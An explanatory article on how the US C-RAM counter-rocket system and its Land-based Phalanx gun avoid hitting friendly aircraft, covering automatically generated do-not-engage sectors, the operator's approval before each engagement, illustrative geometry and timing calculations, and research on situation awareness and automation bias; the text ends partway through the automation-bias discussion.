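# Counter-rocket and air defence systems: blocked sectors and human checks against friendly fire

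## What counter-rocket systems do and why they endanger friendly aircraft

Counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems detect projectiles heading for a military base and warn people near where they will land. Some also shoot the projectiles down. The US network, called C-RAM, combines radars, command software, alarms and the Land-based Phalanx, a 20 mm gun that the US Navy first used to protect ships from missiles. Aircraft often fly through the airspace the gun fires into, so the software closes a "do not engage" sector around each friendly aircraft it tracks, and a human operator must approve each engagement (the whole sequence from choosing a target to firing at it).

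### The request from Iraq

Mortars are quick to use and hard to locate, and a crew can set rockets to fire remotely or after a delay. Bloodsworth (2009), in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives*, a briefing from the C-RAM programme office, called them weapons of choice for both regular and irregular forces. Graswald, Shaydurov and Rothe (2007), in *Analysis Of Weapon Systems Protecting Military Camps Against Mortar Fire*, noted that guerrillas frequently attack from urban areas, where the rules of engagement usually forbid a counterstrike. Defenders must then stop the projectile itself.

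In June 2004 the multinational corps command in Iraq sent an urgent request for a counter-rocket defence. The Army validated the request in September and ran a proof-of-principle test in November. According to the Pentagon test office's 2006 report, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005, and the gun went to one forward operating base there in May 2005. Rider (2008), in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, instead traced the start to a request from the Army Chief of Staff in May 2004, and dated the first successful interception to March 2006.

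Later accounts are less reliable about when the gun reached Iraq. A timeline from MDAA, an advocacy group for missile defence, places it there in the summer of 2004, before the Army's first test, and lists a successful test in Iraq in June 2010. Taking 2010 as the year the system arrived would be five years too late, since the test office was already describing a gun in the field in 2006. In Defense.info's *C-RAM* (2018), an Army general recalled that it took 11 months to go from request to deployment, which fits the earlier dates of June 2004 and May 2005.

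The speed came from using equipment the services already had. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, a 2012 handbook entry, lists the military's existing radars and air defence command system and the Navy's gun, with a commercial alarm added. The hurry caused problems that the test office was still finding in 2006, when units had only ad hoc organisation and tactics and neither the Army nor the joint staff had adopted C-RAM as a regular programme. But by then the system was already required to let commanders attack projectiles in flight "without causing collateral damage or aircraft fratricide". Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

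### One mortar round, from launch to interception

If one ignores air resistance, a mortar bomb fired at 45 degrees at a base 5 kilometres away takes about 32 seconds to arrive and lands at about 220 metres per second. At 60 degrees it takes 42 seconds. The flight time in seconds is √(2R tan θ / g), where R is the range, θ the angle of the barrel above the horizontal and g the acceleration of gravity. Air resistance changes these figures somewhat, but half a minute is the right order of magnitude.

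The defenders can't use the bomb's whole flight time, because a radar first has to see it rise above the hills and rooftops and then follow it over enough of its arc for the software to fit a curve. The software extends the curve forward to find the point of impact and backward to find where the crew fired from. At Joint Base Balad in Iraq, the defenders sent patrols to the firing point.

The best step-by-step account also comes from Balad. In *Even inside the wire, keeping us safe is no simple task*, Richmond described the room where soldiers watched the radar tracks. When something fast appeared, a person had to judge whether it was a real rocket or mortar round or just something like a golf ball at high speed, to use one officer's comparison. Once the battle captain had confirmed it, an operator set off the loudspeakers ("Incoming!"), but only in the part of the base where the software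 expected the impact. Meanwhile, another crew member had a finger on the trigger for the guns, and the officer in charge had to consider "certain precautions", which Richmond didn't specify, before giving the command to fire.

An air defence captain interviewed in Iraq for Klevemann's *C-RAM system protects deployed service members* (2008) spoke of having 10 seconds to get into a bunker. A longer-range radar can give more time. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012), a weak source, reports that the Swedish Giraffe radar at an Australian base in Afghanistan gave 20 seconds or more of warning against rockets.

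The gun has even less time, because it fires only at projectiles predicted to land in the area it defends, and the software has to finish that prediction first. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a briefing from the manufacturer Raytheon, divides the gun's own work into searching, assigning a target, tracking it, recommending fire, firing and assessing the kill. During the burst, the system measures the angle by which the shells are missing and keeps correcting the aim.

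*Big guns protect Balad* (Shah, 2009) gives the rate of fire as 75 rounds a second, and MDAA puts the average engagement at 300 rounds, which makes a four-second burst. Army Technology's *C-RAM system* reports that a burst of the same length brought down the target in a live-fire exercise in Oklahoma. The gun reaches roughly two kilometres. A bomb falling at 220 metres per second crosses that distance in nine seconds, so the burst takes up nearly half the time the bomb is in range. Any check for friendly aircraft has to happen before the bomb comes into range or in the few seconds that remain.

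### Why the danger to aircraft is built in

The bases that most need such a gun tend to be large, and large bases tend to have runways. Balad, which housed more than 25,000 people, launched F-16 fighters, Predator drones and MC-12 surveillance aircraft. In August 2021 the gun was protecting Kabul airport in the last days of the American evacuation. Defense Daily reported that attackers aimed five rockets at the airfield and that C-RAM destroyed one. The gun had to operate near aircraft because it was defending the airfield itself.

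A mortar bomb is a small target, so even in a successful interception nearly all of the 300 shells miss it. They keep flying in the direction the gun fired them, and that direction changes as the gun follows the bomb down. Anything between the gun and the bomb, or beyond the bomb, is at risk.

The designers did address the danger to people on the ground. Martin's briefing acknowledged that the Navy's usual armour-piercing shell could kill people when it fell, so the land version fires an explosive shell that destroys itself in the air if it hits nothing. Martin claimed that this "eliminates" collateral damage. Kenney (2012), in the Army article *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, wrote more cautiously of reducing injuries on the ground. The shell still endangers a helicopter anywhere along its path to the point where it bursts, and so does the burst. Under the emergency order "hold fire"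 in US doctrine, crews must stop even missiles already in flight from reaching their targets if that is technically possible, but they cannot stop a 20 mm shell once it has been fired.

An air defence weapon can hit a friendly aircraft because its crew or software mistakes the aircraft for an enemy, or because the aircraft is in the line of fire when the weapon shoots at a real target. Mistaken identity is possible with the Phalanx, since Martin lists jets and helicopters among the targets against which Raytheon had proved it. But the line of fire is a more constant worry for a gun that shoots at mortar bombs beside a runway. The C-RAM programme director told Rider that the system had automatically aborted some possible engagements so that its shells would not endanger friendly aircraft.

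### People, machines and the air picture

The shipboard Phalanx was built to fire without waiting for a person's approval. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), described weapons of this class as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". In automatic mode, such a weapon engages whatever meets its criteria. A human is "on the loop" if they watch the weapon and can stop it, and "in the loop" if it must wait for their approval before each engagement. Raytheon offered the land version for use with a person in the loop or autonomously, so the army operating the gun chooses the mode.

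The US military's control of air defence units involves a trade-off between protecting friendly aircraft and engaging threats quickly. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on air defence, distinguishes two types of control. Under centralised control, a unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each target, which is meant to keep the risk to friendly aircraft as low as possible. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only by exception, which makes the unit more likely to hit a hostile aircraft or missile as soon as it comes within range. Aircraft normally fall under centralised control. Calling a distant headquarters would be pointless when a mortar bomb is nine seconds from impact, and the doctrine leaves C-RAM to the base's own operations centre.

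That person in the operations centre, like the software, can only act on the air picture, which is the combined display of all tracked aircraft and projectiles and the identity assigned to each. Radars supply the positions. Part of the identity comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. According to the doctrine, C-RAM units exchange information with the users of the airspace to protect friendly forces, but are generally not considered part of the centralised joint air defence network. The quality of the picture at a given base therefore depends heavily on local connections. In Martin's sketch of the trailer-mounted gun, both the IFF radar and the link to the site's command system are labelled "optional".

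### Three ways to keep fire and aircraft apart

The most obvious protection is to identify every aircraft before firing at it. Under "weapons tight", which US doctrine treats as the normal status, units may fire only at targets identified as hostile. For this to work, the aircraft must carry working IFF equipment set to the current codes, the ground station must be able to send a query and receive the reply, and the crew must have time to look at the result. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a civilian aircraft without military codes.

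Missile batteries are meant to shoot at some aircraft, so identifying the target is the natural way to protect friendly ones. Identification offers less protection from a counter-rocket gun. Its crew will seldom confuse a mortar bomb with a helicopter, because the bomb is small and fast and follows a ballistic curve. But the crew can identify the bomb correctly and still not know that there is a helicopter one kilometre behind it.

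Another way is to close part of the sky to aircraft. US doctrine divides airspace into engagement zones, and in each zone one kind of weapon, such as surface-to-air missiles or fighters, is normally responsible for dealing with threats. Where zones overlap on the map, planners may separate them by altitude. Missile crews therefore meet fewer friendly fighters in their zones, even where friendly flights aren't formally banned. The doctrine allows missiles and fighters to share a zone only when commanders have high confidence in the air picture and firm control over who is where.

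Closing airspace takes planning, orders that reach every pilot, and pilots who navigate accurately enough to obey them. In Iraq this meant coordination across several services. Beckham's *First joint airspace conference takes place in Iraq* describes a corps-level cell that had to work with an Air Force control centre at Balad, a Marine one at Al Asad and other airspace management systems across the country. Closing airspace also requires air that aircraft can do without, which an airfield lacks. A commander can route aircraft around a gun for much of their flight, but they eventually have to fly low and slow to land beside the area it defends. Closing that airspace permanently would shut the airfield, which would serve the attackers' purpose.

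The remaining option is to close part of the sky to fire and let the aircraft go where they need to. This is the idea behind the do not engage sector and the "programmable and dynamic no-engage sectors" that Martin listed among the features of a good base defence system. It requires nothing of the target and very little of the pilot, but it depends heavily on the air picture. The radars must have found the aircraft, someone or something must have marked it as friendly, and its position must be fresh, because an aircraft on approach at 75 metres per second moves 300 metres during a four-second burst. The information must also reach the gun in a form that can stop it firing. Bloodsworth's diagram of C-RAM shows such a link, on which the command software and the gun exchange tracks of aircraft, tracks of incoming rounds and a message called the fire permit.

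Closing sectors to protect friendly aircraft puts people at the base at risk. If a mortar bomb comes down through a closed sector, the gun does not fire and the bomb lands. The method also does not protect an aircraft that is missing from the air picture, because no sector is closed for it.

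## How Land-based Phalanx blocks fire around friendly aircraft

C-RAM's software automatically creates each "do not engage" sector and moves it with the friendly aircraft inside. To do this, it needs combined tracking data on aircraft and projectiles, but the Army's radars for the two belonged to different branches. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021), a panel discussion among retired officers, Lieutenant General Bob Lennox described how the programme linked the air defenders' Sentinel radar to the field artillery's mortar-locating radars. Northrop Grumman's FAAD C2 (Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control) software links them.

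### From the radars to the fire permit

The Sentinel radar finds the aircraft. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), it scans in all directions and can pick out hovering helicopters and small, low-flying objects against ground clutter. It also has its own IFF interrogator. In Bloodsworth's 2009 diagram of the network, the Sentinel sends FAAD C2 an "air track report" on each aircraft. The diagram also shows a "drop track" message, presumably for when the radar has lost an aircraft, and a "keep alive" signal to show that the link still works.

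Other sensors detect projectiles. One of them, the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, covers 360 degrees out to about 7.5 kilometres. The radars report a "state vector", normally an object's position and velocity at a given moment. Acoustic sensors pick up the sound of the launch. They report the launch time and, apparently, an ellipse on the map that probably contains the firing point.

FAAD C2 then has to work out which reports from different radars refer to the same object, a step the Army calls correlation. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists correlation first among the software's jobs in C-RAM, ahead of evaluating the threat, giving warning and directing the engagement. Some leaders on the bases didn't understand how the system evaluated threats. Randall McIntire, a retired brigadier general who commanded a C-RAM battalion in Iraq, told the Missile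 Defense Advocacy Alliance panel that he had to explain to them why a gun hadn't fired at a projectile that passed over it but was going to land outside the area the gun defended.

If the round threatens the area, FAAD C2 alerts the gun. In Bloodsworth's diagram, the link between them carries the fire permit, the tracks of aircraft and projectiles, the gun's status and the progress of the engagement. The last two presumably travel from the gun to FAAD C2. The projectile's track directs the gun's own search radar to the round. Once that radar has found the round and the system has determined that it threatens the defended area, the tracking radar takes over. An operator must also approve the engagement. The fire permit then allows the gun to fire.

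The diagram does not show which computer checks for aircraft. FAAD C2 could compare the aircraft's positions with the line of fire and withhold the permit if they are too close. Or the gun's computer could use the aircraft tracks to work out which directions are closed, which would explain why the tracks are sent to the gun. The two companies' marketing fits either arrangement. Martin did not specify which computer would enforce the no-engage sectors on Raytheon's list. Northrop Grumman's undated data sheet, *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control*, lists "fratricide prevention" among the inputs FAAD C2 uses to plan which weapon fires at which target, and when. Both computers may run a check.

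### How much is public

The term "do not engage sector" became public mainly through one slide. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) wrote that C-RAM "autonomously creates" such a sector around friendly aircraft to prevent fratricide. He cited slide 28 of a programme overview by Mike Van Rassen, the officer who directed C-RAM. The overview was on an Army website but now seems hard to find.

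There is other evidence for the sectors besides that slide. Martin's briefing, which is nine years older than Scharre's study, calls them "programmable and dynamic", which suggests that a crew can set some in advance while others follow moving aircraft. Northrop Grumman's infographic *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control* (2023) advertises the same function in vaguer words, claiming that the software identifies friend and foe in real time "to enable safe interception in a dynamic airspace". The programme director's remark to Rider about automatically aborted engagements is also consistent with such sectors. But all this evidence comes from people who built or sold the system, and Scharre was relying on one of them. The Army manual doesn't mention sectors in its descriptions of the gun and of FAAD C2.

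No public document gives a sector's width, the age of the data behind it or the rule for an aircraft that the system has lost track of. The programme must have much better evidence. Bloodsworth described a team that analysed every engagement, whether it succeeded or failed, normally within 24 hours for major events, and received the data over links for classified material. In a briefing the following year, he said that the programme fielded no modification without a safety confirmation and a separate report on the system's capabilities and limitations. So the programme office, unlike outsiders, can probably tell how often a sector has stopped the gun and whether any aircraft came closer to the shells than it should have.

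### How wide a sector has to be

Simple geometry gives a rough idea of the size. The numbers in this example are invented, and none comes from the C-RAM programme.

Suppose an aircraft flies across the line of fire at 70 metres per second, 1,500 metres from the gun. That is about 250 kilometres per hour, a plausible speed for an aircraft coming in to land. The radar may have its position wrong by 100 metres. The position is also two seconds old when the gun uses it, and a shell needs another two seconds to cover the distance. In those four seconds the aircraft flies 280 metres. The gun therefore has to stay clear of the reported position by

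100 + 70 × (2 + 2) = 380 metres.

A gun is aimed by angle, so the software has to convert the 380-metre margin into degrees. At 1,500 metres, it spans arctan(380/1,500), or about 14 degrees. The same margin applies on the other side of the aircraft, so the blocked sector is about 28 degrees wide. In general, the margin is e + v(d + t), where e is the tracking error, v the aircraft's speed, d the age of the data and t the shell's time of flight. Dividing the margin by the distance to the aircraft gives the tangent of the angle on each side.

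At 3,000 metres, the same 380-metre margin is only about 7 degrees on each side, so a distant aircraft blocks less of the sky than a near one. But 7 degrees is a little too low, because a shell slows down as it flies and would need at least twice as long to go twice as far. With four seconds of flight instead of two, the margin grows to 520 metres and the angle to about 10 degrees.

The example also treats the burst as a single shot, but an average burst lasts about four seconds. The gun follows the falling bomb during that time, so a line of fire that was clear at the first shell may be moving towards the aircraft by the last. The 380-metre margin is enough if the software can stop a burst as soon as the aim comes too close. If it can only check before the first shell, the margin must also cover the aircraft's movement during the burst, which increases it to 660 metres, or 24 degrees each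 side.

The software could make the sector smaller by centring it on where the aircraft will be in four seconds. The example allows for the aircraft having gone either way, but a radar track normally includes speed and heading, so the sector would need room only for the tracking error and a change of course or speed. A pilot who turned or braked at 1 g, a hard manoeuvre for a transport aircraft, would end up about 80 metres from the predicted spot. The margin would then be 180 metres and the angle about 7 degrees, half the angle in the example. This only works with fresh data, because the error from a manoeuvre grows with the square of the time and exceeds 300 metres after eight seconds.

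### The cost in defended sky

The table shows how much of the horizon the gun can't defend while sectors are closed. The invented aircraft stays at 1,500 metres, and only the age of the data changes. The last column assumes four such aircraft whose sectors do not overlap.

| Age of data | Margin | Angle each side | Horizon closed by one aircraft | Horizon closed by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 380 m | 14° | 8% | 32% |
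| 4 seconds | 520 m | 19° | 11% | 42% |
| 6 seconds | 660 m | 24° | 13% | 53% |

With four aircraft nearby, four seconds of extra delay would increase the closed part of the horizon from about a third to just over half. A faster data link therefore helps the people on the ground as well as the pilots. A more accurate radar also helps, but less so in this example, where halving the tracking error would cut the margin by 50 metres and getting the data one second sooner would cut it by 70 metres.

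The table is based on the assumption that a sector closes a whole slice of sky, from the horizon to straight overhead. A sector that also had an upper and a lower edge would block much less of it. A cone of 14 degrees around one aircraft covers about 3 per cent of the dome of sky above the gun, and four of them cover about 12 per cent. The gun could then fire over or under an aircraft if the radar measured the aircraft's height accurately. The Sentinel radar measures height as well as direction and distance, so the system has the data it needs for these narrower sectors, but whether it uses them has not been published.

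A second gun can recover some of the loss. Martin recommended at least two per site, placed so that both could engage the same target, and the U.S. Army manual tells platoon leaders to position them in pairs where possible. Both were mainly concerned with coverage and the gun's short range, but pairs also help when friendly aircraft are nearby. For example, if a bomb is 800 metres due north of one gun and a helicopter is 1,500 metres due north, directly behind the bomb, that gun must not fire. From a second gun one kilometre east of the first, the bomb and helicopter are about 18 degrees apart. The helicopter's blocked sector, with the same 380-metre margin, extends only 12 degrees to each side, so the second gun may fire. These figures are again invented and ignore height. If the bomb and helicopter were close together, neither gun could fire safely.

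The width of the margin around friendly aircraft is partly a judgment, because a wider margin lets more bombs through and a narrower one brings the shells closer to the aircraft. Most of a large base is open ground, so a bomb may land in an empty field, whereas a burst that hits a transport aircraft could kill everyone on board. This favours a generous margin, but less strongly if the aircraft is an unmanned Predator and the bomb is heading for a crowded dining hall. A system could in principle use smaller sectors for drones than for aircraft carrying people, but there is no public sign that C-RAM does.

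### Shells that destroy themselves

The gun's self-destructing shells are a separate safeguard, meant to protect people on the ground. The shipboard gun usually fires over open water, where a shell that misses falls into the sea, so its standard round, the Mk 149, can be a solid penetrator. The land version's explosive shell, the M940, is also incendiary and carries a tracer.

Martin says in his briefing that this shell eliminates collateral damage, but concludes only that it reduces the damage from falling shot. The second claim is more plausible, because a shell that bursts still drops fragments and no fuze works every time. Martin gave no failure rate. If, for illustration, one shell in a hundred failed to destroy itself, an average burst of 300 would drop about three live shells on the area below.

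Self-destruction does not protect an aircraft between the gun and the point where the shells burst. Beyond that point it gives some protection, because only fragments carry on. The self-destruct distance therefore sets an outer limit to the region in which aircraft need a blocked sector. Martin didn't give the distance, so it is unclear whether the aircraft at 3,000 metres in the example would need one.

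### Aircraft the sector does not protect

Scharre argued that the automated safeguard tracks friendly aircraft "with greater precision and reliability than human operators could". This must be right about the geometry, because nobody can work out the changing angles from the gun to four moving aircraft in the few seconds available. He also thought that the system could in theory complete engagements safely and lawfully on its own, but this larger claim holds only if the air picture shows every friendly aircraft nearby with the correct identity and position.

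Hills and buildings can hide a low-flying helicopter from a radar on the ground, which is one reason the Sentinel should, according to the manual, have a clear view all round. FAAD C2 can fill some gaps with tracks from other services' radars, received over military data links. The U.S. Army has also developed a receiver, with a range of 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres), for the position and identity reports that some aircraft broadcast. It planned to connect the receiver to the air defence planning workstation in 2018, about 12 years after the gun was first fielded, to help keep commercial aircraft and air defence apart. The workstation is separate from FAAD C2, and the plan did not mention whether the aircraft's reports would also reach the gun.

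An aircraft that the radar has lost is harder to handle than one it never tracked. Suppose the Sentinel loses an aircraft behind a hill. If the software deletes the blocked sector at once, the aircraft loses its protection while it is still nearby. If the software keeps the sector for ten seconds, the aircraft could fly 700 metres in that time, so the sector has to grow to match. Eventually the sector would block so much of the sky that the software, or a person, would have to delete it.

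Missing data can either stop the gun from firing or let it fire when an aircraft is in the way. If the link to the gun breaks and no fire permit arrives, the gun should not fire, which is at least safe for aircraft. If the track of one aircraft is missing, the air picture looks just as it would if that aircraft weren't there, and the permit can go out as usual. The "keep alive" signals would reveal that a radar had gone off the air, but not that a working radar had failed to detect a helicopter.

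Scharre described sectors around friendly aircraft, but some aircraft are neither clearly friendly nor clearly hostile. According to the manual, the IFF on the Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles, sorts aircraft into "positive friend, possible friend, or unknown". Friendly and civilian aircraft that don't answer could end up in the last group. For a gun whose targets are mortar bombs, the safest rule would be to close a sector around everything that flies and isn't a projectile. This would protect civilian aircraft without anyone having to identify them, but it would block more of the sky. The diagram allows for such a rule, since the message to the gun is an "air picture track" and not a "friendly track". If C-RAM only protects aircraft that it has positively identified, then that protection depends heavily on equipment that was ageing. In 2017 the Army was designing a new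 circuit card to replace obsolete parts in the IFF interrogators of several systems, including the Sentinel.

The software can also correlate tracks incorrectly. If it merges the tracks of two aircraft flying close together, it blocks one sector where it should block two. Treating one aircraft as two is safer for the aircraft but blocks fire in more of the sky than necessary.

Finally, the sector must be in the right place relative to the gun. The Sentinel measures direction and distance from its own position, which may be several kilometres away, so the software needs the exact position and orientation of both. A radar misaligned by one degree would misplace an aircraft five kilometres away by about 90 metres, nearly all of the 100 metres that the example allowed for tracking error. Larger errors happen, and a misaligned radar contributed to the shooting down of Flight 752 near Tehran in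 2020. At a base with only one Sentinel, such an error would shift every sector around the gun in the same direction, and the aircraft on the display would still look properly spaced. A second radar covering the same sky would help expose the error by showing the same aircraft in a different place.

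## The C-RAM operator as the last check before firing

C-RAM's other safeguard, the operator who approves each engagement, may know about an aircraft that the software has missed.

### What the operator checks

The clearest public description of the job is three sentences from a 2015 essay by Sam Wallace, quoted by Scharre, who identified him as a C-RAM operator. Wallace wrote that operators verify that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the engagement zone. Then one of them "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. By his account, operators do not aim the gun or directly control its fire.

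The operator can answer the question about the target largely from its track. That check was still needed, especially early on, when the radars produced false alarms, as McIntire told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel. The question about aircraft is harder, because the bomb's track doesn't help answer it and only the software can work out the angles in time. The operator presumably makes a coarser check of whether any friendly aircraft are flying in that part of the sky.

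This account comes from one man, who gave it while arguing against a proposed ban on autonomous weapons. It fits Richmond's report from Balad, although there a battle captain, an officer in charge and a crew member with a finger on the trigger shared the work. "The operator" may therefore be a small crew, and the officer in charge may have been responsible for checking for aircraft.

Wallace also put the operator's approval before the gun starts tracking. If he had the order right, the software makes the final check, because a blocked sector can still stop the gun after the operator has approved. The programme director's remark about automatically aborted engagements fits this.

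### Manual and automatic engagement

David Shank, a retired colonel who was McIntire's operations officer in Iraq, told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance panel in 2021 that the gun could engage manually or automatically. His words were "a manual or as you were a automatic engagement". Soldiers say "as you were" to correct a slip, so he may have meant only that the gun could engage automatically. But he went on to talk about manual engagements, so the crews evidently had both options.

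Shank described manual engagement as the faster option. As the crews gained experience, false alarms fell and they learned where attackers usually fired from. They were then ready to engage manually instead of waiting for a second sensor to detect the attack. It seems that the usual procedure required two sensors to agree and that a person who recognised the pattern could stand in for one of them. This saved seconds but removed a cross-check on whether the projectile was real. Shank didn't suggest that the crews also shortened the check for aircraft.

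It is also unclear whether "automatic" meant that nobody had to approve the shot. A gun can search, track and aim by itself but fire only when someone presses a button. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes two British official statements about Phalanx that leave the same ambiguity. In November 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a person had to authorise weapons release even for the few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, that find their own targets. But British military doctrine describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can "destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, using self-destruct rounds", the land version's ammunition. Both statements can be true if "authorise" sometimes means switching the mode on.

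None of these accounts gives dates for the two modes or the share of engagements in each. Scharre wrote in 2016 that a person remained in the loop for C-RAM. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) wrote that US doctrine required this to reduce the risk of fratricide, but they relied largely on Scharre's work, so this is hardly independent confirmation. There is no public information on how often crews in Iraq used automatic engagement in the early years, or whether they did so with aircraft nearby.

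### Three human roles and the circuit breaker

Scharre distinguished three roles a person can have when using a weapon. An essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to engage accurately. A moral agent judges whether an attack is worth the harm it may do. A fail-safe stops the attack if the weapon goes wrong or circumstances change.

His example is an American air strike in Serbia on 17 April 1999. An F-15E crew was using a camera in a weapon's nose to steer it towards a suspected radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the weapon diverted it into an empty field. The crew were essential operators because they guided the weapon, moral agents because they decided that the target wasn't worth destroying a church, and fail-safes because they called off the attack.

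The C-RAM gun aims itself and could in principle finish an engagement without its operator. Scharre saw the operator mainly as a fail-safe, though he also wanted to keep the role of moral agent. Destroying a mortar bomb harms nobody, so the operator has less room for moral judgment. The remaining choice is between protecting the people under the bomb and protecting the people in a nearby aircraft, and whoever set the width of the blocked sectors has already made most of that choice.

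Scharre's main argument for approving every shot is that it limits repeated errors. He drew on normal accident theory, Charles Perrow's account of why complex systems fail. In a "tightly coupled" system, each step follows the last so quickly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Scharre compared the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. If the gun has to wait for a person's approval before each engagement, a fault that sends one burst towards an aircraft can't send another until that person agrees.

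He measured the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system can do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment someone corrects it. If an operator must approve each shot, the harm should be limited to one engagement at most. In automatic mode, it depends on how fast a supervisor notices the error and reacts. If a burst lasts four seconds and the supervisor needs five to understand what is happening, they can't save the aircraft already in the line of fire, though they may save the next one.

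A circuit breaker does not prevent the first mistake, however, and one mistake is enough to bring down an aircraft. The operator also has to notice that something is wrong, whereas a stock exchange's breaker trips automatically at a set price. A burst that passed close to an aircraft missing from the display would look to the operator like any other burst. Scharre accepted that approval doesn't always prevent the first error, because the Patriot missile crews of 2003 were in the loop and still shot down friendly aircraft. But he thought those crews kept isolated errors from turning into "mass fratricide".

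To prevent the first mistake, the operator has to catch it before approving the shot, which takes time and good information.

### How long the operator has

The operator has whatever time the projectile's flight leaves after the machines have done their part. Suppose, for illustration, that the radars need 4 seconds to detect a projectile and predict its path, and that the gun needs 4 seconds for its burst. If the flight lasts 25 seconds, the time left for the check is

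25 − 4 − 4 = 17 seconds.

A mortar crew that fires from close by leaves the operator very little time. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb fired at 45 degrees from about 3 kilometres away stays in the air for 25 seconds. One fired from about 700 metres away lands after 12 seconds, which leaves the operator only 4 seconds.

The subtraction is generous because it assumes the gun can keep firing until impact. The table also shows what happens if the burst has to end three seconds earlier, or if four bombs arrive together and one operator has to approve a shot at each. The last column assumes that four guns are free and can fire until impact.

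| Flight time | Time to check one bomb | If the burst ends 3 s before impact | Time per bomb if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 17 s | 14 s | about 4 s |
| 12 s | 4 s | 1 s | 1 s |

Even the 17 seconds give less protection than they seem to if the operator approves early. An operator who spends 4 seconds on the check approves 8 seconds after launch, but the gun opens fire 21 seconds after launch. In the 13 seconds between, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 910 metres. The software keeps moving the blocked sector during that time, but the operator's approval is still based on the aircraft's earlier position. For the human check to add much, the operator has to do it late, or keep watching and be able to withdraw the approval.

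Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argued that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven.

In one of the studies behind those figures, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the cars from memory on a top-down view of the road and judged their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

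If the same holds for radar displays, an operator with 17 seconds could take in where the aircraft are but might still misjudge how fast they are approaching the line of fire. With four seconds, the operator would learn their rough positions at best. But unlike a volunteer watching traffic, a trained operator may have a display that shows each aircraft's speed, and may have been following the aircraft for an hour before the bomb appears. Following them beforehand probably matters more than anything the operator can do after the alarm.

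ARI's rule would probably not cover C-RAM, because the proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems for which any delay would be unworkable. Scharre made a similar concession in a footnote. He wrote that a person can improve on a chess computer when there is plenty of time, but adds nothing and may introduce errors with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He compared this to automatic defences against mass missile and rocket attacks, which could easily come too fast for a human operator.

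### When both checks use the same air picture

A second check is worth most when it fails for different reasons from the first. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(sector fails) × P(operator fails, given that the sector failed).

Suppose, again for illustration, that when a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, the software fails to block the shot one time in a thousand, and that the operator then approves one in ten of those unblocked shots. The chance that both the blocked sector and the operator fail is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

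Now suppose the sector failed because the aircraft was missing from the air picture, and the operator is looking at the same picture. The operator will probably miss the aircraft too. If the operator's chance of missing it rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 9 in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 with no operator. So an operator who depends on the software's picture would prevent only one accident in ten, while the operator in the first calculation would prevent nine in ten.

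Training could easily hide the difference between overlooking an aircraft on the screen and never being shown it. Instructors can display a friendly aircraft and see whether a trainee approves the shot, but that measures how often the trainee overlooks a displayed aircraft. It doesn't show whether the trainee would know about one missing from the screen.

Real failures would probably be a mix. If half came from a wrong air picture and half from a software fault that left the aircraft clearly visible on the display, the operator's failure rate would average 0.5, and the combined figure would be 5 in 10,000.

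The operator needs a source of information that doesn't pass through the same radars and software, such as an air traffic controller who has just cleared a helicopter for take-off. A flight schedule, a camera or a view of the runway could also help. Under US doctrine, C-RAM units should exchange information with the users of the airspace, so some crews probably had such a source. Wallace didn't say what he had besides the display. These sources may also have differed from base to base, in which case the same gun and software were safer for aircraft at one airfield than at another.

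The extra check can also stop the gun from firing when it should. An operator who hesitates, or who mistakes a real mortar bomb for a false alarm, lets the bomb land. If operators wrongly refused 5 in every 100 sound engagements, they would let through 5 bombs that the gun could have engaged, usually when no aircraft was in danger.

### Whether operators overrule the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid too much, may keep an operator from using even good independent information. It leads people to miss problems that the aid doesn't flag, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

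In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others did not. Those without the computer did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

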